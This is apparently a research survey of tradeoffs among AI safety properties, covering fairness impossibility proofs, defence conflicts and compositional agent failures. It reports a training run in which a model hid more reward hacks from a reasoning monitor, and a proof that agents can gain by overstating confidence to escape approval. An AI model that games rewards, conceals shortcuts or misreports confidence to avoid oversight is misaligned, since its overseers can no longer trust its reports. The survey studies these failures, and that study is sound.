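Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, kept the model and the intervention fixed and changed the language. In each simulation, ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a facility where an authority figure becomes increasingly coercive, including sexually. Some or all of the ten received an instruction, in English, to refuse coercion and protect vulnerable people. Fukui scored the group's conversation with a Collective Pathology Index:

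CPI = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Here, z is the number of standard deviations above average, and a higher total is worse. Software counted sexual and protective keywords and treated text in brackets or between asterisks as private thought.

Giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but raised it from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Fukui calls this "alignment backfire". Fukui describes the experiment as preregistered in the abstract, but in the main text calls it exploratory and reports that it confirmed none of its four original hypotheses. The Japanese effect is also uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the standardised difference runs from 0.06 to 1.92.

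A second experiment covered 16 languages in 1,174 simulations. Fukui divided the languages by the sign of the change in the first stage and got two groups of eight. The instruction clearly lowered the index in the group that includes English, Russian and Turkish. In the other group, the overall slope was slightly positive but not statistically different from zero. A cautious reading is that the instruction helped in about half the languages and did little in most of the rest. Dutch, Italian and French had the largest increases, so the split doesn't follow the usual contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures.

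The measure matters here too. The difference between the two groups came entirely from private thoughts, since sexual content and protective speech responded about equally in both. Fukui varied the weights in the index from 0.5 to 1.5 and the difference remained each time, but none of those variations removed private thoughts. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, interprets these thoughts as withdrawal from the group. A reader who doesn't consider this bracketed text harmful would see a much smaller reversal. The authority figure's order to stay silent raised the refusal rate in both languages, from 52% to 74% in Japanese and from 62% to 75% in English. Fukui objects that the Japanese refusals mostly appealed to group harmony and rarely confronted anyone, which neither keyword counts nor refusal rates would show.

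Fukui also tried two other models and reports that the English benefit reappeared but the Japanese backfire did not. This is weak evidence that the sign depends on the model, because the instruction did not increase protective speech by the required 20% in either language on either model.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

A training run at Google shows how an intervention can look good on one measure because it damages another. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of earning a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

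| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

A team that judged safety by reading the model's reasoning would record a large improvement, while a team that examined the solutions would record a decline. The last row concerns oversight, because a monitor that reads only the reasoning can't catch a shortcut that the reasoning never mentions. Such a monitor could have caught at most 88.8% of shortcuts at the start of training and at most 63.6% by the end.

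The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, but this doesn't show how often it took shortcuts. Suppose it took 1,000 in some period at the start and 1,260 in a similar period at the end, a 26% increase in line with the signs in the solutions. The number it didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would fall only from 888 to about 801. That is a fall of about 10%, so the 61% fall in wording would greatly exaggerate the fall in openly mentioned shortcuts.

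The run was small and did not contribute to a released model. The penalty probably caused the change in how often the model mentioned shortcuts, because that rate stayed about the same in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning.

### Robustness and interpretability since 2019

The cell for robustness and interpretability shows how a finding can lose its support when researchers apply it to a new kind of model. In 2019, researchers reported that adversarial training made the gradients of image models easier to read. A gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the model's answer. It often looks like noise in an ordinary model, but tends to follow the outlines of the object in an adversarially trained one. That is a plus for interpretability, at least for people who explain image models with gradients. However, *SoK* reports that the clearer gradients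 also help attackers reconstruct training data.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) gives a possible reason to expect a benefit in other models too. A model in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so several features share the same neurons and are hard to separate. In toy models, adversarial training made the network drop features that small changes to the input could easily disturb, which reduced the need for the remaining features to share neurons. The study does not establish whether real models lose superposition in the same way, or whether losing it would make them easier for people to understand.

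Simpler representations might not be enough to make a model more interpretable. Some researchers judge interpretability by the size of a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a given task. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses adversarial training to test whether representational simplicity and circuit size agree, and finds that they can disagree. A cell that gets a plus when interpretability is measured by simplicity may therefore not get one when it is measured by circuit size.

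The newest evidence from language models concerns a different question. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies simplified networks that researchers build to stand in for a language model, with features that people can label. If the labels describe the model's real computation, the same features should stay active when somebody rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. The study measures the overlap as

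J = features active for both sentences / features active for either

In several families of open models, this overlap fell substantially when the researchers searched for wordings that would reduce it. The search may have missed the worst wording, so the true minimum may be lower than the lowest overlap they found.

Low overlap might mean that the explanation is poor, but it might also mean that the model computes something different for the new wording. According to the study, only a robust model should be expected to have stable features. Robustness may therefore be necessary for explanations to stay stable under rewording, which is a reason to hope for a plus in this cell. But none of this work measures whether adversarial training helps people understand a language model, so the cell should be left blank. Copying the plus from the 2019 image models would mean relying on a result from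 a different kind of model and a different measure.

### Shared factors behind the signs

*SoK* explains changes like these for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Its central idea is that a defence affects an unrelated risk by changing how much a model overfits or memorises its training data. A model overfits when it performs better on its training data than on new data. Memorisation is defined for each record as the difference that training on it makes to the model's chance of classifying it correctly. The survey lists ten factors that influence one or both, such as training set size and model capacity.

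Adversarial training can harm privacy. To make a model resist altered inputs, it fits the model's decision boundary around altered versions of the training records, and the model memorises some of those records. They then have more influence on the model's outputs, which differ more between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. An attacker can use that difference to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference.

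*SoK* turns this into a rule. If a factor correlates in the same direction with a defence's success and with a risk, the defence should raise the risk. If the directions differ, the defence should lower it. The survey's tables contain six factors that adversarial training and membership inference share:

| Factor | Success of adversarial training | Risk of membership inference | Prediction for the risk |
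| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Distinguishability of training records** | + | + | Higher |
| **Model capacity** | + | + | Higher |
| **Size of the training set** | + | − | Lower |
| **Share of rare cases** | − | + | Lower |
| **Reliance on stable attributes** | + | − | Lower |
| **Distance of records from the boundary** | + | − | Lower |

Four of the six factors predict that adversarial training lowers the risk of membership inference, but experiments show that it raises the risk. *SoK* handles such disagreements by asking experts which factor dominates. For membership inference, the dominant factor is distinguishability, because attackers exploit it directly. The size of the effect also depends on conditions that researchers keep the same when they compare models with and without the defence, such as capacity and the amount of training data. More training data reduces the extra risk from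 adversarial training, and greater capacity increases it.

*SoK* tested the rule on two pairs that nobody had measured. For the first, it predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make people's data harder to reconstruct from the model's outputs, because those outputs would differ less between groups. With ten attributes per person in census data, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. *SoK* also predicted that the benefit would disappear with more attributes, which make reconstruction harder anyway. With 20 attributes, the error was 0.93 with or without fairness training. With 30, it was 0.94 with fairness training and 0.95 without it.

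The second prediction was that publishing explanations of a model's decisions would help an attacker learn about its training data as a whole. The attacker tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the people in the data, where guessing would be right half the time. The success of an attack on one type of explanation varied with two other factors, again as predicted:

| Condition | Attacker's accuracy |
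| --- | --- |
| 15 attributes | 81.1% |
| 25 attributes | 66.1% |
| 35 attributes | 50.4% |
| Smallest model (5,762 parameters) | 47.6% |
| Largest model (733,314 parameters) | 69.9% |

A team that measured only the smallest model would record no effect, although the same explanations leak a lot from the largest model. Both predictions were correct, but two is a small sample, and the researchers chose these pairs because they already had the software.

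The attacker's knowledge can also reverse a sign. Differential privacy normally makes it harder to infer the overall composition of the training data, but the risk can increase if an attacker knows the training settings and adapts to them. The model stays the same in both cases, so a cell for this pair would need to include an assumption about the attacker.

### Conflicting demands for stability

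Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, locate the cause of tradeoffs in the properties themselves. They treat each property as a demand for invariance, meaning that the model's behaviour should stay the same when something else changes:

| Property | What changes | What the model should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Robustness** | The environment the data come from | Perform equally well |
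| **Fairness** | A protected attribute, such as sex | Decide in the same way |
| **Privacy** | One person's presence in the training data | Give almost the same outputs |
| **Explainability** | Relevant or irrelevant features of the input | Respond predictably to the first and ignore the second |

A tradeoff arises when one goal requires a model to respond to something that another requires it to ignore. For example, a fairness rule might require a model that predicts disease from hospital records to give predictions with the same distribution for men and women. If sex affects the disease, the rule makes the model less accurate. If sex and disease are linked only because of how one hospital collected its records, the rule may lower accuracy on those records and raise it at other hospitals. The sign of the fairness-accuracy cell therefore depends on what caused the pattern in the data and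 on where the team measures accuracy.

Binkyte and colleagues conclude that developers need a causal model, which is a diagram of what influences what. With this model, developers could block the unfair influence of sex while keeping its medical influence. In their simulation, causal knowledge improved all four properties without reducing accuracy. This shows that the tradeoffs can sometimes be avoided, but the designers of a simulation know its causes because they chose them. Nobody has a comparable diagram for the text used to train a language model. The paper also mostly examines tradeoffs between one property and accuracy or usefulness, and it does not cover oversight.

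*SoK* gives another reason to doubt that one remedy will satisfy every property. Models that rely on stable attributes, as causal models should, are less vulnerable to membership inference but more vulnerable to attacks that infer the composition of the training data, because that composition is one of the stable patterns they learn.

### Would a table of factors be steadier?

*SoK* suggests replacing the single table of defences and risks with two smaller steps, one from defences to factors and one from factors to risks. If D holds the effect of each defence on each factor, and R the effect of each factor on each risk, a rough estimate of a cross-effect is

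C(i → j) ≈ Σ_f D(i, f) × R(f, j)

where f runs over the factors. This calculation can change the sign of a cell even if every sign in D and R stays the same. Suppose adversarial training raises distinguishability by 3 units and moves records 2 units further from the boundary. If each unit of distinguishability adds 2 points to the attacker's success, and each unit of distance takes 2 points away, the total is 6 − 4 = +2. With more training data, distinguishability might rise by only 1 unit, and the total would be 2 − 4 = −2. (The numbers are invented.) The factor tables would show which quantity to measure before trusting the cell.

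Factor tables aren't necessarily smaller than a direct table. With seven defences, eight risks and ten factors, a complete pair of factor tables has 70 + 80 = 150 entries, while a direct table has 56. *SoK* fills in only 50 of the 150, but those entries also yield predictions for many untested pairs, of which the survey lists 14. Some pairs, such as adversarial training and poisoning, share too few factors for a confident prediction.

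The entries in a factor table can also depend on context. Overfitting raises the risk of membership inference, but experiments suggest that it lowers the risk of attacks that infer the composition of the data, and nobody has explained why. *SoK* records correlations, and a correlation found in one setting may not hold in another. Summing over factors also assumes that a change in a factor has the same consequences whichever defence caused it. Engineers who multiplied risks along a chain of parts found this assumption doubtful.

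For language models, most of the factors have yet to be identified. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as one candidate, since steering a feature would also disturb any others that share its neurons. Features are laid out differently in different models, which would explain why the signs differ too, but they present this only as a hypothesis. If they are right, a team would have to measure and record how much two behaviours overlap inside each model. Meng and colleagues measured something similar when they checked whether one defence reversed another's changes to a model's activations.

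## Can every pair be compatible and the whole set still fail?

Yes, every cell in a matrix of joint feasibility can correctly be marked "compatible" even when no system meets all the requirements. Each cell records only whether two properties can both reach stated levels in one system. The clearest proof that the whole set can still fail comes from research on fairness, where the requirements are exact enough for algebra.

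### Three error rates that cannot all be equal

Some US courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica studied one such tool, COMPAS, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The company that makes the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that one leads to the other. For any group of people,

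FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk rating.

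The formula follows from counting. Correct high-risk ratings make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk ratings. Multiplying these gives the share of the group wrongly rated high-risk. Dividing that by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. The derivation doesn't depend on how the tool works, so the formula also applies to a judge's guesses.

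Suppose half of one group reoffends and a fifth of another does. We might want a fair tool to have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both groups. Fixing any two of them determines the third:

| Equal in both groups | Result at base rate 0.5 | Result at base rate 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPV = 0.8 and FNR = 0.2 | FPR = 0.2 | FPR = 0.05 |
| PPV = 0.8 and FPR = 0.05 | FNR = 0.8 | FNR = 0.2 |
| FPR = 0.2 and FNR = 0.2 | PPV = 0.8 | PPV = 0.5 |

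Here is a check of the first row, using 1,000 people in each group. In the first group, the tool correctly flags 400 of the 500 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 100 (20%) of the 500 who don't. In the second, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 who reoffend and wrongly flags 40 (5%) of the 800 who don't. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct.

Any two of the rates can be equal if the data predict reoffending well enough. Except for a tool whose high-risk rating is always wrong, all three can be equal only if the base rates are the same or the high-risk rating is never wrong, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups. In the data ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

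A matrix of these three requirements has three cells, all marked "compatible". The conflict appears in none of the pairs, so it is an irreducible three-way interaction.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a high or low rating. They considered three conditions:

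- Among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% should reoffend.
- The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups.
- The average score of people who don't reoffend should be the same in both groups.

All three properties can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. With equal base rates, a tool can satisfy all three by giving everyone the same score, but a court couldn't use that score to distinguish one person from another.

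Small tolerances don't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, the data must be close to one of the two exceptions. Larger tolerances can help. Suppose PPV, FPR and FNR may each differ by up to ten points between the two groups in the example. A tool could then have a PPV of 0.85, an FNR of 0.25 and an FPR of 0.13 in the first group, and 0.75, 0.15 and 0.07 in the second. As with a pair, whether a trio is feasible depends on where the team sets the limits.

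Whether a table captures the conflict also depends on the choice of rows. Chouldechova treats equal FPR and equal FNR as a single criterion, called error rate balance. A table that lists error rate balance and equal PPV has one cell for the pair, and a minus in that cell records the conflict. Merging requirements can therefore turn a three-way conflict into a pairwise one, but a team with a longer list wouldn't know which requirements to merge until it had found the conflict.

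### When pairs are enough

The sides of a triangle show how this can happen. Any two sides meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three. If each side represents the systems that meet one requirement, any two requirements can be met together, but no system meets all three.

The same thing can happen with scores. Suppose a team requires at least 0.90 on each of three properties and has three models to choose from (the scores are invented):

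| | Safety | Robustness | Oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Model 1** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| **Model 2** | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| **Model 3** | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For each pair of requirements, some model meets both, but no model meets all three. Sending each request to a randomly chosen model doesn't help either. If the scores are success rates, the combination's scores are averages of the models' scores. Each model's three scores add up to 2.40, so any combination's scores also add up to 2.40, and the team needs at least 2.70 to meet all three requirements.

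Checking pairs is enough when only one numerical setting can change and each requirement is met over an unbroken range of values. For example, suppose a team can change only the threshold at which a filter blocks a prompt, and human reviewers check every blocked prompt. The system is safe enough with a threshold of up to 0.6, it blocks few enough harmless prompts from 0.3 upwards, and the reviewers can keep up from 0.5 upwards. Each pair of requirements overlaps, and all three overlap between 0.5 and 0.6. This always works because the requirements that set the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit are compatible, so that lower limit can't be above that upper limit. Every value from one limit to the other meets all the requirements.

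Helly's theorem, which the Austrian mathematician Eduard Helly discovered in 1913, extends this to more dimensions. It applies to convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Given a finite list of convex requirements in d dimensions, with at least d + 1 of them, the theorem guarantees that all can be met together if every group of d + 1 can. Along one dimension, pairs settle the matter. In two dimensions a team has to check every group of three, as the triangle shows. For four properties, the amount of checking is:

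| Dimensions the team can adjust | Groups to check | Number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pairs | 6 |
| 2 | Groups of three | 4 |
| 3 or more | All four together | 1 |

With three or more dimensions, the theorem does not make four properties any easier to check, because the only sufficient check is to look for a system that meets every requirement at once.

Real requirements might satisfy these conditions when a team has finished training and is adjusting a single setting, such as a filter's threshold or the strength of steering. Each score then needs to be acceptable over one unbroken range of the setting, as it will be if it only rises or only falls as the setting increases. The conditions might also hold when a team divides requests between two models, because the team adjusts only the share that goes to the first model, and average success rates change in a straight line with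 that share. Checking pairs is therefore enough for two models, but not for three, as in the example above.

Some sensible requirements aren't convex. For example, a team that must treat identical prompts identically can send them all to the first model or all to the second, but can't split them at random. When the acceptable options have a gap like this, a table of pairs can miss a conflict among three requirements, even along one dimension. Suppose one requirement is met at low and medium settings, another at medium and high, and a third at low and high. Each pair shares a setting, but no setting meets all three.

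Training a model is much further from meeting the conditions of Helly's theorem. It adjusts millions or billions of parameters, and there is no reason to expect the acceptable values to form a convex set. Averaging the parameters of two good models often produces a bad one. A team choosing how to train a model therefore can't use the theorem to justify checking only pairs.

### Impossibility results for AI systems

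Nobody appears to have proved that three of the four properties in this comparison (safety, interpretability, robustness and oversight) are possible in pairs but impossible together. Proofs about related goals show what such a result might look like.

One concerns agents that state their confidence before acting. A supervisor approves an action only if the agent's confidence is above a threshold. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that such an agent can't always choose the best action, report its confidence accurately and act without asking for approval, if some tasks are beyond its reliable competence. For illustration, suppose the best action has a 70% chance of success and the threshold is 80%. The agent has three options:

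| Action | Reported confidence | Result | What the agent gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action, 70% chance | 70% | Has to ask | Autonomy |
| Best action, 70% chance | 80% | Acts alone | Accurate confidence |
| Safer action, 90% chance | 90% | Acts alone | Helpfulness |

Each pair of goals is achievable, but all three together would require 70% to be above 80%.

Lovén and colleagues also explain why training may push an agent towards the second option. Their standard penalty for inaccurate confidence is the square of the error, so reporting 80% instead of 70% incurs a penalty of only 0.1² = 0.01, multiplied by the weight on accuracy. If the reward for acting alone is greater than that penalty, the agent gains by exaggerating its confidence. This result is closely related to oversight, since the approval threshold is a form of it. But Lovén and colleagues exclude robustness and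 safety from their analysis, and they don't cover interpretability.

Another result concerns advice that could help either an attacker or a defender. In an example from *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026), an attacker and a defender each guess which of two places holds a treasure. If only one picks the right place, that player gets all of it, and otherwise they split it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an AI system tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's average rises to three quarters. If it tells both, each still gets half, so public advice doesn't help the defender.

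Their main theorem covers contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss and neither side can necessarily work out its best strategy unaided. Three conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI system always gives the defender enough information to find the best defence.
- In at least one contest, the attacker still can't find the best attack.
- The system doesn't know who is asking, so both sides get the same advice.

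The proof relies on the best attack being much easier to calculate once the best defence is known. In almost all such contests, an attacker who knows the best defence only has to solve a set of linear equations. Any two of the conditions can still hold if the attacker can't work out the best attack without help, because the system can advise only the defender, everyone, or nobody.

The third condition is a circumstance rather than a goal, and a developer that can't identify its users can't avoid it. For that developer, the theorem describes an ordinary conflict between helping defenders and not helping attackers. A pairwise table could record the conflict if its heading stated that the users are unidentified.

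The theorem also requires the system to help the defender fully in every contest, which is an extreme standard. Mattsson and colleagues give another example in which revealing part of the information helps the defender without helping the attacker, but revealing all of it doesn't. A developer who accepts slightly less than maximal helpfulness might therefore avoid much of the harm, but the theorem does not show how much.

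A third result comes closer to the usual lists of trustworthy properties. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) cites proofs that a classifier with two possible answers can't be private, fair and highly useful at once. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is private and fair but useless.

The word "trilemma" does not always refer to a proof. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes an "Alignment Trilemma" of effective optimisation, faithful measurement and robust generalisation, but presents it as an engineering checklist and says one method may improve all three. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states a theorem that no method of verifying alignment can simultaneously approve only aligned systems, approve all of them and always finish in a practical amount of time. These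 are properties of the verification method, so the theorem doesn't show that any properties of an AI system conflict.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Components can also be safe separately and unsafe together. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't publish anything, and another can publish but can't access the records. Together, they can publish the records. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe, meaning that nothing forbidden can be reached from either set alone, while their union is unsafe.

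In the smallest example, two capabilities together unlock a forbidden third. Spera claims that this failure can't arise in any pairwise graph. That is true of the paper's graphs, where an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to get the second. In such a graph, two agents together can reach only what at least one of them can reach alone.

A cell in a pairwise interaction matrix can describe what happens when two items are both present, so the cell for reading records and publishing could be marked "forbidden together". If x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 when the corresponding capability is present and 0 when it is absent, the danger is x₁x₂, which is a pair term. A table of pairs can therefore represent the danger in Spera's smallest example, although a graph of single-step links cannot.

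The table misses a danger that requires three conditions together. Suppose the records are encrypted, so publishing them in readable form requires access to the files, the decryption key and a way to publish. Any two of these are harmless, so every cell is blank, but all three are dangerous together. The danger is now x₁x₂x₃, and every pair term is zero. A table of pairs is enough only if each minimal dangerous combination, meaning one that becomes safe when any member is removed, has at most two members.

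Spera's example of an agent that books a trip to Paris includes a step of this kind. To find the best price, the agent needs the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. If finding the best price were forbidden, a pairwise table of those three capabilities would show no conflict. Another step, offering a discounted bundle, also lists three preconditions: a flight booking, a hotel booking and travel insurance. But booking the flight already unlocks the insurance, so the flight and hotel bookings are enough. Counting the preconditions of each step would therefore exaggerate how often pairwise checks fail.

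To find out how common joint preconditions are, Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Records with joint preconditions |
| --- | --- |
| **ToolBench G3** | 47.4% |
| **TaskBench DAG** | 36.5% |
| **Both together** | 42.6% |

The 42.6% includes steps with only two joint preconditions, which a table of pairs can record. Spera doesn't report how many steps had three or more, so the share the table can't record could be anywhere from zero to 42.6%. The records also show ordinary tool use, not dangerous outcomes. An automatic rule identified the preconditions in ToolBench. Spera's replications on two other benchmarks were still pending.

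The proof of the main theorem is sound, but the theorem conflicts with another in the paper, according to which adding capabilities always brings diminishing returns. In the smallest example, an agent given either capability alone has one capability, but an agent given both has three. Spera has filed a provisional patent on methods of checking safety with hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join any number of items, and so has a commercial interest in the claim that pairwise models are inadequate.

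### The case for checking only pairs

Duddu and colleagues take the opposite view. Their method, Def\Con, predicts whether defences for a machine-learning model will work together. It reduces any combination to ordered pairs, an approach they call "principled and not limiting". Each defence acts before, during or after training. For an earlier defence and a later one, the method asks two or three of these four questions:

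| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Do both act at the same stage? | Go to step 2 | Go to step 3 |
| 2 | Does the later one change the whole model or all the data? | Conflict | Compatible |
| 3 | Does the earlier one make use of a security risk? | Go to step 4 | Compatible |
| 4 | Does the later one protect against that risk? | Conflict | Compatible |

A watermark illustrates the last two steps most easily. An owner can mark a model by planting a backdoor, so that images with a small white patch always get a chosen label. If a copy of the model responds to the patch the same way, the owner has evidence of theft. The owner might also prune the model, removing some of its parameters to get rid of backdoors planted by attackers. But pruning can remove the owner's backdoor too, because the method doesn't separate the two kinds. In a model that estimates people's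 ages from photographs, pruning cut the watermark's success rate from 100% to zero.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, under which two defences count as compatible if they act at different stages. They scored both by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs correctly identified and the share of conflicting pairs correctly identified.

| Test | Def\Con | Simpler rule |
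| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 pairs from earlier research | 90% | 40% |
| 30 newly tested pairs | 86% | 36% |

Both tests used image classifiers or similar models, and the 30 new pairs involved only a clothing dataset and a dataset of faces. The 86% figure was 81% before Duddu and colleagues adjusted the defences' settings. At that point, eight of the 30 pairs conflicted, and Def\Con had missed three of them. Better settings removed one of those three conflicts, but one that remained was between adversarial training and pruning. On the face images, accuracy under attack was 37% with adversarial training alone and fell to zero after pruning.

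Missed conflicts matter more as the number of defences grows. Even after the adjustment, only 23 of the 25 pairs (92%) that Def\Con predicted to be compatible were compatible. Three defences form three pairs, so if errors are independent, the chance that all three predictions are right is 0.92³, or about 78%. For six defences, which form 15 pairs, it is about 29%.

That calculation still assumes that correct results for every pair would be enough to judge the whole set. Def\Con makes the same assumption, and the paper's appendix states it formally as a rule that a set of defences conflicts if and only if at least one pair in it conflicts. Duddu and colleagues don't prove the rule. They acknowledge in the appendix that larger combinations can introduce conflicts of their own, and they leave a full test to future work.

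The rule is plausible when a conflict consists of one defence completely destroying something another relies on, as pruning did to the watermark. It is less plausible when damage is partial. Suppose a watermark has to work on 80% of test images to count as evidence. Pruning alone leaves it working on 90%, and further training alone leaves it working on 88%. Each is compatible with the watermark, and let us assume they are compatible with each other. If each preserves its usual proportion, the two together leave 0.90 × 0.88 = 79%, and the watermark fails. (These figures are invented.)

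This example has no three-way interaction if we measure effects by multiplication. The table fails because its cells record only "conflict" or "compatible". If they gave the size of each effect, a team could predict the 79% from the pairs. In the fairness example, more detail about each pair would not change the answer, because each pair really is compatible.

Duddu and colleagues tested some combinations of three defences. Their paper lists six, chosen because Def\Con predicted that they would work. Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026), a summary from their research group, presents these results as the first evidence that three defences can be combined effectively. The six trios show that some sets of three are compatible, but eleven defences can form 165 trios, so six are weak evidence that three defences will work together whenever every pair does.

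One of the six raises doubts about the other half of the rule, that a single conflicting pair makes the whole set fail. The trio combines a watermark in the training data, fairness training and a watermark in the model's answers. On the face images, the answer watermark worked 78% of the time alone and 62% with the data watermark, which Duddu and colleagues counted as a conflict. With fairness training added, it worked 73% of the time. Fairness training may have partly repaired the conflict, but different settings could also explain the improvement, since adjusting the settings for the pair alone had raised its result to 70%.

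Another trio may have failed in a way that its pairs did not predict. It combines adversarial training, explanations of the model's decisions and a watermark in its answers. These are the errors in the explanations, where lower is better:

| Defences | Clothing images | Face images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations only | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| With adversarial training | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| With the watermark | 0.11 | 0.55 |
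| With both | 0.96 | 0.17 |

On the clothing images, adding the separate effects predicts an error of 0.21 for the trio, but the reported error is 0.96. The face images show no similar gap. The 0.96 may also be a misprint, because two other trios in the same results have identical figures for the clothing images despite using different defences. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the three-way failure is real.

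## How often do interactions of three or more matter in practice?

In one test of AI agents, about 11% of the combinations of three changes were unsafe even though every single change and every pair was safe. In another test, the figure was about 0.5%. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. The fairness proofs show only that such interactions are possible, not how often they occur.

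### Agents that update themselves

An AI agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that determines what the model sees, remembers and can do. Some harnesses now change with use. An agent might store a fact in its memory, revise its own standing instructions, save a procedure for later (a "skill") or gain a new tool. Zhang and colleagues asked whether updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In their opening example, one update adds Bob to the group who may see bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Bob can see that account only after both updates.

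The researchers used Qwen3-32B throughout and generated the updates with existing methods for improving agents. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm. The updates were of three kinds: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. Each test case combined a user's request with updates of different kinds.

To test a pair, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. To test a triple, they ran all eight configurations: no updates, each update alone, each pair, and all three together. A triple was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first seven configurations and could still do its task. If the agent was then unsafe with all three updates, they counted an irreducible three-way failure.

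| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AgentDojo** | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| **Agent-SafetyBench** | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | not tested (only 9 eligible) |
| **Agent Security Bench** | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

A pairwise matrix would have marked all 18 of the unsafe triples as safe, even if every cell in it was correct.

Chance could account for some of these failures. Language-model agents often behave differently when a run is repeated, and the paper reports no repeats. If an agent misbehaved in 0.5% of runs regardless of its updates, about 0.5% of the eligible triples would fail the eighth run by chance, which is the rate on Agent Security Bench. The AgentDojo counts are also consistent with chance, because the rates for pairs and triples are similar. Zhang and colleagues did check the agent's tool calls and their consequences for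 evidence that each failure depended on the combination, which is some reassurance, but repeating the eight configurations several times would be more convincing.

In some of the 18, three small increases in risk might just have added up to an unsafe action, in the same way that pruning and further training together could weaken a watermark too much when neither did so alone. A team could have predicted such a case without testing any triples by measuring how close each single update brought the agent to failure.

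### Why the rates differ so much

The rate for triples was about 21 times as high on AgentDojo as on Agent Security Bench. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers built the cases.

The AgentDojo experiment used 60 versions of one banking request, which asks the agent to calculate a refund, with one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update. The 540 candidate cases therefore contain only nine different triples, each tried with all 60 versions. A single prompt update that works badly with the shared memory and tool updates could have caused all 15 failures.

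Agent Security Bench covers ten roles, including finance, law and medicine. The researchers generated updates while the agent did one task, then tested them on other tasks in the same role, where an update might have little influence. They had also discarded 61 of 235 packages of updates in an earlier round of checks. Both choices would tend to lower the failure rate.

The 18.2% for pairs on Agent-SafetyBench comes from 11 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common such failures are in deployed agents, and none of these rates should be read as such an estimate.

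The rates also provide little evidence about tradeoffs among properties, because memory entries, prompts and tools are interventions, not properties. The study measured their joint effect on one property, safety, while requiring the agent to remain useful. Whether a triple of these interventions is safe doesn't show whether safety, interpretability and oversight are compatible.

Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that stores possible interactions in a hypergraph and checks a combination only when the agent is about to use it. The monitor checked only a fifth to a third of actions and missed three of the 43 unsafe pairs, whereas checking every action missed one. But these results don't include the 18 unsafe triples, which were the main reason for using a hypergraph.

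### Searching combinations of defences

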